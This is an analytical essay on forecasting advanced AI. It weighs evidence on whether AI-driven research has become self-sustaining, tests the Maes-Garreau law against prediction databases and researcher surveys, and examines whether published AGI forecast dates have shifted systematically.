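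The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, which means each point must add about 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no effect on their productivity, the gain is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold. To reach it, Claude would have to make the staff nearly twelve times as productive.

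The conclusion is less secure than the gap suggests. If AI software has been improving tenfold a year, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which Anthropic's figure exceeds. The gain may also have come late, and if it all came during the last eight of the 16 points, it was 19% a point. On the other hand, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% a point, too low even for the reduced threshold. Staff salaries are also only part of the cost of research, so a fourfold rise in staff productivity raises total research effort less than fourfold. The most reasonable reading is that the loop was getting stronger but hadn't become self-sustaining. The paper's calculation doesn't include the models released in autumn 2026, since two of the researchers were already summarising the paper for METR (2026) that July.

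Most of the other evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing all their own code to copying snippets from a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. Willison (2026) highlighted an OpenAI chart of how much its researchers spend on coding agents. The figures below are all self-reported.

| Measure | Change | Reported by |
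|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times, from 2024 to spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used by coding agents | 100 times, in six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Daily spending on agents by the median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

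The OpenAI figures measure inputs to research, and lines of code are only an intermediate product. They show that researchers find the agents useful enough to pay for, but not how many more discoveries researchers make with them. The decision test comes closest to measuring judgement, though Anthropic both built the model and ran the comparison.

Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, but it has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Claude could lead research without doubling that pace if it has mostly taken over work that wasn't holding the research up. Naam found similar evidence in OpenAI's data, which showed that the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI lengthened only slowly between June and October.

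Early gains may also overstate what is to come. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples and can reach only the low branches. It clears those quickly and then contributes little until someone builds a taller robot. Each better model would bring a spurt of progress that could look like the start of an intelligence explosion. A similar spurt happens if AI improves only one part of a process. If two steps use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient.

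The small gains that AI models made in METR's NanoGPT test fit this account, since people had already found most of the easy improvements. Two of the most active human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. An AI that can test unsuccessful ideas with little effort might eventually do well at such work, provided that each trial doesn't use much computing.

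AI might also accelerate its own progress in some abilities and not others. It could get rapidly better at optimising code, where a program can check the result, while improving at the old pace on problems that are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in all abilities. Such partial acceleration would satisfy the equations of an intelligence explosion without bringing the change that Vinge or Kurzweil had in mind, so early signs of it would not be enough to date a singularity.

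In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Better data could considerably reduce the uncertainty in these forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also point out that competitive pressure may make companies reluctant to share such figures.

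## Whether forecast dates cluster near forecasters' own careers

A forecaster who could defend either a low or a high value for the returns to research might favour whichever gives a convenient date. Critics suspect that forecasters of different ages find different dates convenient. A date late in their lives would let them benefit from the technology, and a date after they retire would spare them the embarrassment of being wrong. If forecasters often chose dates for either reason, their forecasts would depend partly on their ages.

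### From Maes's talk to Kelly's law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz. Some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She looked for everyone who had publicly predicted when this would happen, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the years matched in every case, in an account reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how closely the years matched.

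The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while writing his book *Radical Evolution*, and suggested that people tend to predict that any technology that looks achievable will arrive within their own lifetimes. In 2007 Kevin Kelly combined the two observations in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. The "point" is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. According to Kelly's Maes-Garreau law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

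Kelly gathered all the singularity predictions he could find and the predictors' birth dates. In about half the cases, the singularity was due before the predictor died, even on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100. That falls short of the "most" that the law claims, and Kelly said he hadn't researched many other predictions to confirm the law. He also suggested that, fear of death aside, people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they place whatever they can imagine before then.

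Kelly's law is a much weaker claim than the pattern Maes reported, because it only requires the predicted date to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, not near their seventieth birthday. If a 30-year-old expects superhuman AI in ten years, the forecast fits Kelly's law, but the date is 30 years before they turn seventy.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The strict form of the lifetime explanation, which is closest to Maes's version, is that forecasters choose a date just before they expect to die. The retirement explanation is that they choose a date just after their careers end, when a mistake can no longer hurt them. A third explanation is that they choose a date about twenty years away, whatever their age.

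*Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasons for the twenty-year figure, from his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that twenty years is close enough to get attention and far enough away to allow for several breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Technologies that will matter within five or ten years are mostly in limited use already, so a bold short-range forecast is easier to doubt. He added that twenty years may be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, so his account includes the retirement explanation.

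The table shows the lead time that each explanation predicts, assuming retirement at 65 and death at 80.

| Age when forecasting | Lifetime | Retirement | Fixed lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 35 years | 20 years |
| 45 | 35 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 60 | 20 years | 5 years | 20 years |

A forecast of a singularity in twenty years fits the fixed-lead explanation whatever the forecaster's age, but it also fits the retirement explanation if the forecaster is 45 and the lifetime explanation if the forecaster is 60. Separating these explanations requires forecasters of many ages. Lead times should fall by one year for each year of age if people have their own deaths or retirements in mind, and should not change with age if they just find twenty years an appealing figure.

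### The database of 95 dates

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the lifetime and fixed-lead explanations with a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some sort of date for human-level AI.

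Few of the 95 were in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- If the predictor gave a range, he used its midpoint.
- If the source reported several experts, he used the median expert's date.
- If the prediction was about AI somewhat below or above human level, he used its date without adjustment.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement about whether the predictor meant a range or an end date.

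To test the lifetime explanation, Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the year the predictor could expect to die. They could do this for 55 predictions, of which 12 (22%) fell within five years of expected death. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post by Armstrong from the same year, gives a set of 37 predictions, of which 6 (16%) fell that close. Both shares are close to the 18% that chance would produce if dates were spread evenly over the sixty years centred on expected death.

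Sotala's figures for those 37 people, one prediction each, are widely scattered. He assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. The earliest date fell 41 years before expected death and the latest 184 years after it, and half of the dates fell between 10 years before and 30 years after. The median was only two years after expected death, which is consistent with the lifetime explanation but also with forecasters aged about 50 typically expecting AI in about thirty years. The same figures support the retirement explanation no better, since only five of the 37 dates fell within five years of the year the predictor turned 65.

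Sotala also tested the looser claim in Kelly's law. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later. Counting only each person's earliest prediction left 46, of which 19 fell within the lifetime. These counts are somewhat biased against the law, because Sotala included people of unknown age only when their dates were so late that they would obviously be dead. Among the 37 people whose ages he used, 16 dates fell before expected death, 19 after it and two in the same year, so the share within the lifetime was about half even without the biased cases.

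The evidence for a fixed lead time looked stronger. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for dates 16 to 25 years after they were made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their lead times were distributed much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people in 2012 were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

A peak at around twenty years is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, though. Lead times have to peak somewhere, and forecasters who honestly weighed the same evidence would also tend to give similar answers. The midpoint rule may have added to the peak, because whenever Armstrong read "within forty years" as a range, he counted it as a prediction of twenty years. A commenter on his post suggested that people who expect AI soon are more likely to think the subject worth discussing in public. Predictions would then cluster at fairly short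 lead times even if nobody had adjusted their date to suit an audience.

### Experts, enthusiasts and a misread column

The paper's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates. Of 62 experts, 21 (34%) predicted a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-experts (39%). The paper concluded that both groups probably used the same mental shortcuts.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data recorded how each person had reached a date, but not whether that person was an expert. One of the eight possible entries for method was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil,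 Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec all appeared in both groups because each had given reasons on some occasions and not on others.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original claim, which it takes from a later paper by Armstrong and Sotala.

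Grace's group, AI Impacts, found large differences in predictions when it sorted the predictors by their actual work. The table combines Armstrong's replacement for the faulty comparison with medians from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. "AGI researchers" are people who were trying to build general AI rather than working on other parts of the field.

| Group | Lead time of 10–25 years | Lead time over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
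|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The medians come from 41 predictions, including six by futurists and six by "others", so the medians for those two groups could easily differ in another sample. The 18-year gap between AGI researchers (13 predictions) and other AI researchers (16 predictions) could mean that AGI researchers knew more. It could also come from selection, since people who think general AI is a century away are unlikely to spend their careers trying to build it. AI Impacts observes that such selection would make the group's forecasts too early on average even if nobody in it was biased.

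The replacement figures also weaken the case for a fixed lead time. In the original data, 36% of predictions fell within a ten-year band, but the same share spans fifteen years in the regrouped data, and the peak is mostly due to AGI researchers and futurists. Armstrong still saw a tendency towards lead times of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he called the data incredibly sparse.

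### Age in the cleaned data

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cleaned the database. It removed:

- survey results that the database listed as one person's prediction
- duplicates of the same statement
- repeated predictions by one person less than ten years apart
- entries that weren't about general AI, or that someone had collected in a biased way.

AI Impacts also added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65. It recorded the first year in which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not, instead of taking midpoints. Under this rule, "within forty years" counts as forty years, not twenty. The median date was 2037, seven years later than under Armstrong's rule.

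The correlation between age and lead time was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in lead times. Older forecasters in this sample had nearly the same lead times as younger ones, though they should have had much shorter ones if the lifetime or retirement explanation were correct.

That correlation isn't decisive, because a few very distant dates can hide a real effect of age. The dates predicted by Sotala's 37 people had a standard deviation of 44 years around their expected deaths. If AI Impacts' data were similarly scattered and forecasters' ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, a fall in lead time of a full year for each year of age would produce a correlation of only about −0.26. With 65 predictions, the 95% interval around −0.017 runs from about −0.26 to 0.23, and it would be wider if some ages were missing. So the correlation alone only just rules out the full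 effect, and it can't rule out an effect half that size. The scatter is better evidence against the lifetime explanation, because most people can't be following a rule that typically misses by 44 years.

The cleaned data fit a fixed lead time somewhat better. Early and late predictions had similar lead times, with a correlation of only 0.13 between lead time and the year of the prediction. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this similarity isn't surprising. The typical lead time was also closer to thirty years than twenty.

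### Seniority in surveys of researchers

Surveys of AI researchers avoid one weakness of the database, because their respondents didn't choose to make a public prediction. Neither of the two surveys with suitable data reported an effect of age itself, but they recorded how long ago each person had started a PhD or finished a first degree.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016. More senior researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) slightly later, the opposite of what the lifetime and retirement explanations predict. Each standard unit of seniority went with a lead time about 10% longer, with a 95% interval from 15% shorter to 42% longer. The survey's overall forecast was 45 years away, so if one unit of seniority was about eight years, forecasters thinking of their own death or retirement should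 have given lead times about 18% shorter per unit, which is just outside that interval.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, found a small difference in the other direction. Respondents who had graduated longer ago expected human-level AI a little sooner, but the estimate (−0.089) was barely larger than its standard error (0.077). In both surveys, where respondents had studied seemed to matter far more than seniority. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Respondents who had studied in Asia also gave earlier dates in the 2019 survey, although that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested.

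These results count against the lifetime explanation more than against the retirement one. A wish to be saved by technology could influence confidential answers as much as public ones, but fear of embarrassment, if it matters, should show up in public statements, because confidential answers can't be traced to anyone. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, though only about half of its seven comparisons showed a clear difference in that direction. This fits the idea that people with exciting views speak up more. It doesn't suggest that speakers put their dates safely out of reach, since that would make public dates later than survey dates.

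The respondents were also mostly young. In 2016, half of them had been in the field for six years or less, so few can have been close to retirement or death.

### Five forecasters and their ages

The best-known forecasters of a singularity are easier to check because their birth years are public. The table gives the age each man reaches, or would have reached, during the year in question.

| Forecaster | Born | Forecast made | Forecast date | Lead time |
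|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster | 1911 | 1960, at 49 | 2026, at 115 | 66 years |
| Good | 1916 | 1965, at 49 | By 2000, at 84 | 35 years |
| Moravec, hardware | 1948 | 1988, at 40 | Before 2010, at 62 | 22 years |
| Moravec, machines overtake people | 1948 | 1998, at 50 | By 2048, at 100 | 50 years |
| Vinge | 1944 | 1993, at 49 | 2005–2030, at 61–86 | 12–37 years |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 1948 | 1999, at 51 | 2029, at 81 | 30 years |
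| Kurzweil, singularity | 1948 | 2005, at 57 | 2045, at 97 | 40 years |

Good's date and Kurzweil's 2029 come close to what the lifetime explanation predicts, and on their own they might make it seem convincing. Von Foerster's date doesn't test the explanation, because Kelly's law covers favourable predictions and nobody hopes to live to see an infinite population. Moravec's 1988 date is the only one near a normal retirement, but it was for the hardware alone. His forecast for machines that overtake people in everything fell around his hundredth birthday. He also looked half a century ahead in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), when he considered what growing computer power would do for robots. If his own lifespan had set that horizon, it should have shrunk by seven years between 1991 and 1998.

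Critics usually have Kurzweil in mind. He expects people to merge with machines in the singularity, so he has the motive that Maes described, and he has kept to 2029 since he was 51. His lead time has therefore fallen by a year every year, as it should if the lifetime explanation is right. But a forecaster who trusted a price curve would also keep the same date, and Kurzweil published such a curve. His 2045 date would be an odd choice for someone who wanted to be sure of seeing it, because he would be 97 and few men live that long. It fits Kelly's version of the law only because Kelly assumed that everyone lives to 100.

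The larger problem with these cases is that nearly all the forecasters were about 50 when they made their predictions, so the table can't show whether lead times fall as forecasters get older. At 50, the three explanations predict lead times of 30, 15 and 20 years, and the actual lead times range from 12 to 66 years.

### What the data can't settle

None of the tests with recorded data covers mind uploading, the technology Maes asked about. Uploading might save a person's life, while human-level AI wouldn't by itself. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably fails for human-level AI but could still hold for uploading or a singularity. Asking the same people to date both uploading and human-level AI could test this. If they hope uploading will save them, their dates for uploading should depend on their age, but their dates for human-level AI should not. AI Impacts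 also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner, which would reveal a broader kind of wishful thinking.

Kelly's law has become nearly impossible to test on current forecasts of AGI. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is October 2032, about six years away. Anyone under 74 who expects to live to 80 can expect to be alive then, so almost every forecaster who agrees with that date satisfies the law, whether they based their forecast on hope or evidence.

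The stricter explanations can still be proved wrong, and short forecasts count against them. If a 35-year-old names 2032, that date is about 40 years before their expected death and about 25 years before retirement, so they will still be working when the forecast is tested. The forecast is also much shorter than twenty years, but it is consistent with part of Bostrom's reasoning, since AI is now in wide use and a short forecast no longer requires a string of unimagined breakthroughs.

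Sarma and colleagues say that, within five years, expert forecasts of AGI moved from mid-century towards the near term. None of the three explanations predicts this shift. People thinking of their own deaths or retirements would have kept the same dates, and people who always say "twenty years" would have given dates five years later than before.

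## Whether forecast dates shorten systematically

Some critics of singularity forecasts say the date always recedes. The economist John Quiggin's October 2026 post, *The Singularity has been postponed*, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", and SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) traced the pattern back to the 1950s. Others say the opposite, that forecasters keep moving the date closer, so this year's forecast will look too late by next year.

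Quiggin didn't defend the figure of twenty years. The rest of his post is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. Six weeks later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he leaned slightly towards expecting the AI boom to end but added that "no one can tell for sure". Both charges can still be checked against the record, but only after defining what kind of revision would count as a mistake.

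### When a moving date is a sign of bias

A forecaster has moved a date earlier only if the lead time has fallen by more than the time that has passed. Kurzweil's lead time for human-level AI fell from 30 years in 1999 to 5 years in 2024, but he named 2029 both times. Someone who says "twenty years" every year is moving the date later, even though the lead time stays the same.

A forecaster who already knows that next year's forecast will be 2035 should say 2035 now. Forecasters usually don't know what they will learn, but their possible revisions, weighted by probability, should average to zero. Revisions to earlier and later dates need not be equally likely, since they can differ in size.

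Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, however many years have already passed. The median arrival date is then always 20 years away, and the mean is about 29 years away because AGI takes very long to arrive in some cases. Each year, there is a 96.6% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the mean date moves one year later, and a 3.4% chance that it does arrive and the date moves about 28 years earlier. The expected change is zero, so the forecaster is not making a mistake, even though the date almost always moves later.

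That defence gets weaker with each year that passes without AGI. If the chance were 3.4% each year, there would be only about a 9% chance of seventy years without AGI. Someone who had said "twenty years" since the mid-1950s should have concluded by now that the yearly chance was lower for most of that time.

Forecast dates can move steadily earlier for good reasons. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that progress continues next year, which would put the mean date at 2040, and a 20% chance that it stalls, which would put the mean at 2070. Today's mean is 2046. Next year it has an 80% chance of moving six years earlier and a 20% chance of moving 24 years later. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* disputes the common complaint that people whose beliefs keep drifting in one direction should jump to the end of the trend. In this example, a forecaster who jumped straight to 2040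 would be ignoring the chance of a stall.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. He was writing about the probability of a catastrophe, but the rule applies equally to the probability that AI will arrive by a given year. In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and two years later she raised it to 35%. If her first figure was right given what she knew, the chance that she would ever reach 35% was at most 15/35, or 43%. Her revision was large, but not improbable enough to show that she was biased.

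These probabilities are also better than median dates for this test, because the averaging rule doesn't hold exactly for medians. In the 3.4% example, the median date moves later on average even though the forecaster makes no mistake.

If forecasters use all the available information, one revision shouldn't help to predict the next. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters moved too little at first and had to catch up. If AI forecasters behave the same way, a recent move towards earlier dates is a reason to expect another.

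### The record of revised dates

Each entry in the table gives when the forecast was made, then the forecast date, with the lead time in years in brackets.

| Forecast | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys, HLMI | 2016: 2061 (45) | 2022: 2060 (38) | 2023: 2047 (24) | 2024: 2042 (18) |
| AI Impacts surveys, full automation of labour | 2016: about 2136 (120) | 2022: 2164 (142) | 2023: 2116 (93) | 2024: 2098 (74) |
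| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 2020: about 2070 (50) | 2025: about 2030 (5) | January 2026: 2033 (7) | July 2026: October 2032 (6) |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020: 2050 (30) | 2022: 2040 (18) | | |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, AI that takes over coding | April 2025: about 2028 (3) | December 2025: May 2031 (5) | April 2026: earlier | |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 1999: 2029 (30) | 2005: 2029 (24) | 2024: 2029 (5) | |
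| Moravec, computing power of a brain | 1988: before 2010 (22) | 1998: 2020s (22–31) | | |

The first two Metaculus figures come from Sarma and colleagues, who say only that the estimates went from 50 years to five. The January 2026 figure comes from *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

The forecast dates in the table haven't all moved in the same direction. Kurzweil hasn't changed his date, while Cotra moved hers ten years earlier within two years. Metaculus forecasters moved theirs earlier by decades, then later by about three years, then slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group moved its date later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, but the date for full automation of labour moved almost thirty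 years later.

The top three rows and the group's row contain seven pairs of consecutive revisions. In three pairs, both revisions went in the same direction, and in four they went in opposite directions. This does not resemble the pattern Nordhaus found, but seven pairs are far too few to rule that pattern out, and the two AI Impacts rows come from the same people.

Some of the movement in dates comes from changes in the event being forecast. Moravec's second date is later because it is for a machine costing about 1,000 dollars, while his first was for any machine. Cotra made her event easier to reach by deciding that an AI could be transformative without being able to do nearly everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group rebuilt its model between the first two forecasts and replaced the "superhuman coder" with an "automated coder". The new event sounds no harder to reach, so the change of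 event probably doesn't explain the later date. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029, but he now seems to expect more of machines by then than he did in 1999, so his forecast for the same abilities may have moved earlier.

AI Impacts kept the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) across its surveys but changed whom it surveyed. The 2016 and 2022 rounds invited authors from two conferences, while the 2023 round invited authors from six publication venues. The 13-year shift in the forecast date between 2022 and 2023 could partly reflect the change in respondents.

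### Forecasts from before 1980

Good records of early AI predictions are scarce, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecast date has been receding since then. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found six public predictions from before 1980 in its cleaned database. All six had lead times below 30 years, the median for the whole database. If early forecasters had been like later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been less than 2%.

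This probably exaggerates how optimistic early researchers were, because many sceptics gave no date. *AI timeline predictions* notes that nobody in the original database gave a lead time of more than fifty years until the 1990s. Early sceptics were more likely to say that AI was impossible, which can't be plotted as a lead time, while later ones tended to say that it would take a century or two.

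Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a survey in 1973 whose 63 respondents are better evidence of opinion at the time than six people who chose to speak in public. Their median lead time was 50 years, the third longest in the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared. Michie apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 30 years had to pick one or the other. Even so, his respondents don't look more optimistic than modern researchers.

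Taken literally, Michie's median put AI in 2023, while the 2016 AI Impacts survey put it in 2061. Over the 43 years between the surveys, the lead time fell by only five years, from 50 to 45, so the date moved 38 years later. Over the next eight years, the lead time fell by 27 years and the date moved 19 years earlier. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but they suggest that each critic is describing a real period. The date moved later for decades and has moved earlier since 2022.

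Armstrong and Sotala used the same database to argue that modern forecasters were repeating old mistakes, because predictions that had already failed had much the same lead times as the full set. AI Impacts found a flaw in this comparison. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two groups of twenty-year predictions and one group of thirty-year predictions. The failed predictions have shorter lead times on average than the full set, even though forecasters chose the same lead times in each year. If the failed predictions instead have much the same lead times as the full set, newer predictions must have shorter lead times than older ones.

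Directly comparing public predictions made before 2000 with those made after avoids this problem. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance. AI Impacts counts such stability as some evidence against the forecasters, since their lead times stayed the same even though the world had changed. But it also accepts that a reasonable forecast can look the same after years of waiting, as the forecast with a 3.4% yearly chance does.

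### Why dates have moved earlier since 2020

If AI progress surprised forecasters, their dates should have moved most when the surprises came, and the surveys fit this. The HLMI date moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If forecasters habitually moved the date closer, it would have shifted more steadily, and Metaculus forecasters wouldn't have moved theirs later between 2025 and January 2026.

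The latest news less clearly justifies another large shift in forecast dates. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarised the dispute over recent AI progress on 20 November. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam sees no sign of an acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. None of this affects the dates from the AI Impacts survey, because its latest respondents answered in December 2024.

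A second possibility is that forecasters had enough evidence to expect fast progress and failed to use it. Carlsmith points out that by 2020 at the latest, researchers had published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and that some people bet on them. A reader of his essay replied that the public evidence at the time was also consistent with late dates. OpenAI had said in 2018 that the computing used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so the trend could not continue, and the reader remembers at least a few people arguing that AI progress would then stall unless AGI came first. The true doubling time was closer to six to ten months, which left much more room for growth. Someone who gave a late date in 2020 could therefore have reasoned well from a wrong estimate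 of the doubling time.

Some errors were avoidable, such as Cotra's underestimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, since chip prices were public. But correcting that error accounts for only a small part of her revision. Carlsmith describes a subtler mistake, in which people agree that the next model will be much better and are still shaken when they use it. Forecasters make this mistake if they revise their dates after a release that only continued the trend they expected. To detect it, researchers would need to ask forecasters before each release what they expected and how their date would change.

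Forecasters may also copy one another. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 revisions to economic forecasts made between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to dislike large, sudden changes, and they saw possible signs that forecasts were moving towards a consensus. AI forecasters could do the same, since anyone on Metaculus can see the crowd's forecast. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift in forecasts as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computing models, which they consider independent methods. Yet they also say that Cotra's model and others like it are shaping expectations in research, industry and government. If so, the methods are less independent than they look.

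The survey respondents can't all be repeating a familiar date, though. In 2023, a change in the question's wording moved their HLMI forecast by 17 years, and people repeating a date from the news would have given the same date under either wording.

Selection shapes public debate more than it explains the shift in forecasts. People who expect AI soon, or who have just changed their minds, are more likely to write about it, which affects which individual revisions become well known. But selection can't explain why Cotra changed her own estimate, and it has less influence on surveys that invite researchers by email. However, AI Impacts' response rate fell from 15% to 10% between its last two rounds, so the final five-year shift could partly reflect who answered.

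Commercial interest explains the boldest claims better than it explains the general shift toward earlier dates. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (July 2026), Marcus accused technology executives of making outlandish claims as part of the job. He traced Musk's talk of a singularity back to 2017. A motive already present in 2017 can't by itself explain a change that came after 2020, although the sums at stake have grown enormously. Most academics and Metaculus forecasters also have much less to gain than Musk or Altman, and their dates moved earlier too.

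Easier definitions greatly affect individual forecasts and were the largest single reason for Cotra's revision. On Metaculus, the July 2026 date for "weakly general AI" was four years before the date for the first general AI system, so switching from one question to the other changes the date by more than any real revision since 2025. But easier definitions can't explain the change in the surveys, where even the date for the hardest question, full automation of labour, moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

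The best explanation is therefore that most of the shift came from real surprises and some from avoidable underestimation of progress. The exact size of the shift is less certain, because the biggest survey revision coincided with a change in the sample.

### How short-range predictions have scored

If forecasters had been setting dates too early, most of their short-range predictions should have proved premature. jessicata grades such predictions every year. Of the 11 she evaluated for 2025, eight overestimated what would happen. For example, one commentator predicted that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, but the best score she found was 37.2%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which she judged false.

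Only one prediction, her own, clearly underestimated AI. In 2023 she had thought that AI would still fail at a word puzzle that people find easy, or a similar one. Marcus got full marks for predicting that no single system would manage more than four of the hard tasks on a list.

These grades are hard to reconcile with the record of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who expected too little progress on benchmarks. The most likely reason is that the forecasters were selected differently. The Institute put the same questions to a chosen panel, while jessicata collected notable public statements, and she warns that people who make such statements tend to expect impressive results soon. Her grades are a good reason to discount bold claims about next year, but they provide little evidence on whether 2042 is too early for HLMI.

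Grading a forecast "false" also doesn't show how far off it was. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. By the autumn of 2026, an AI had solved one in 88 hours, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion. People can also disagree about the grade. Readers argued over whether Amodei had meant lines of code, and whether he meant code at Anthropic or everywhere.

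Some of the boldest forecasters did push their dates back as time passed, keeping them about a year away. In 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025, he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that AGI, which he defined as a program as good as he was at proving theorems, would arrive by the end of 2025. He later called AGI in 2026 more likely than not.

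### What data could show a bias

The HLMI date has moved earlier in all three revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Including Cotra and Metaculus forecasters adds little evidence because they were reacting to many of the same models. When many people move their forecasts earlier because of the same release, their revisions are not independent and should be treated as closer to one observation than to many.

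Economists have better data. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper, uses forecasts of British inflation for seven dates, typically with 23 monthly forecasts for each. All seven dates had passed, so the researchers could compare the revisions with the final errors as well as with one another. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) showed that combining several events makes the test more powerful when there are only a few forecasts for each.

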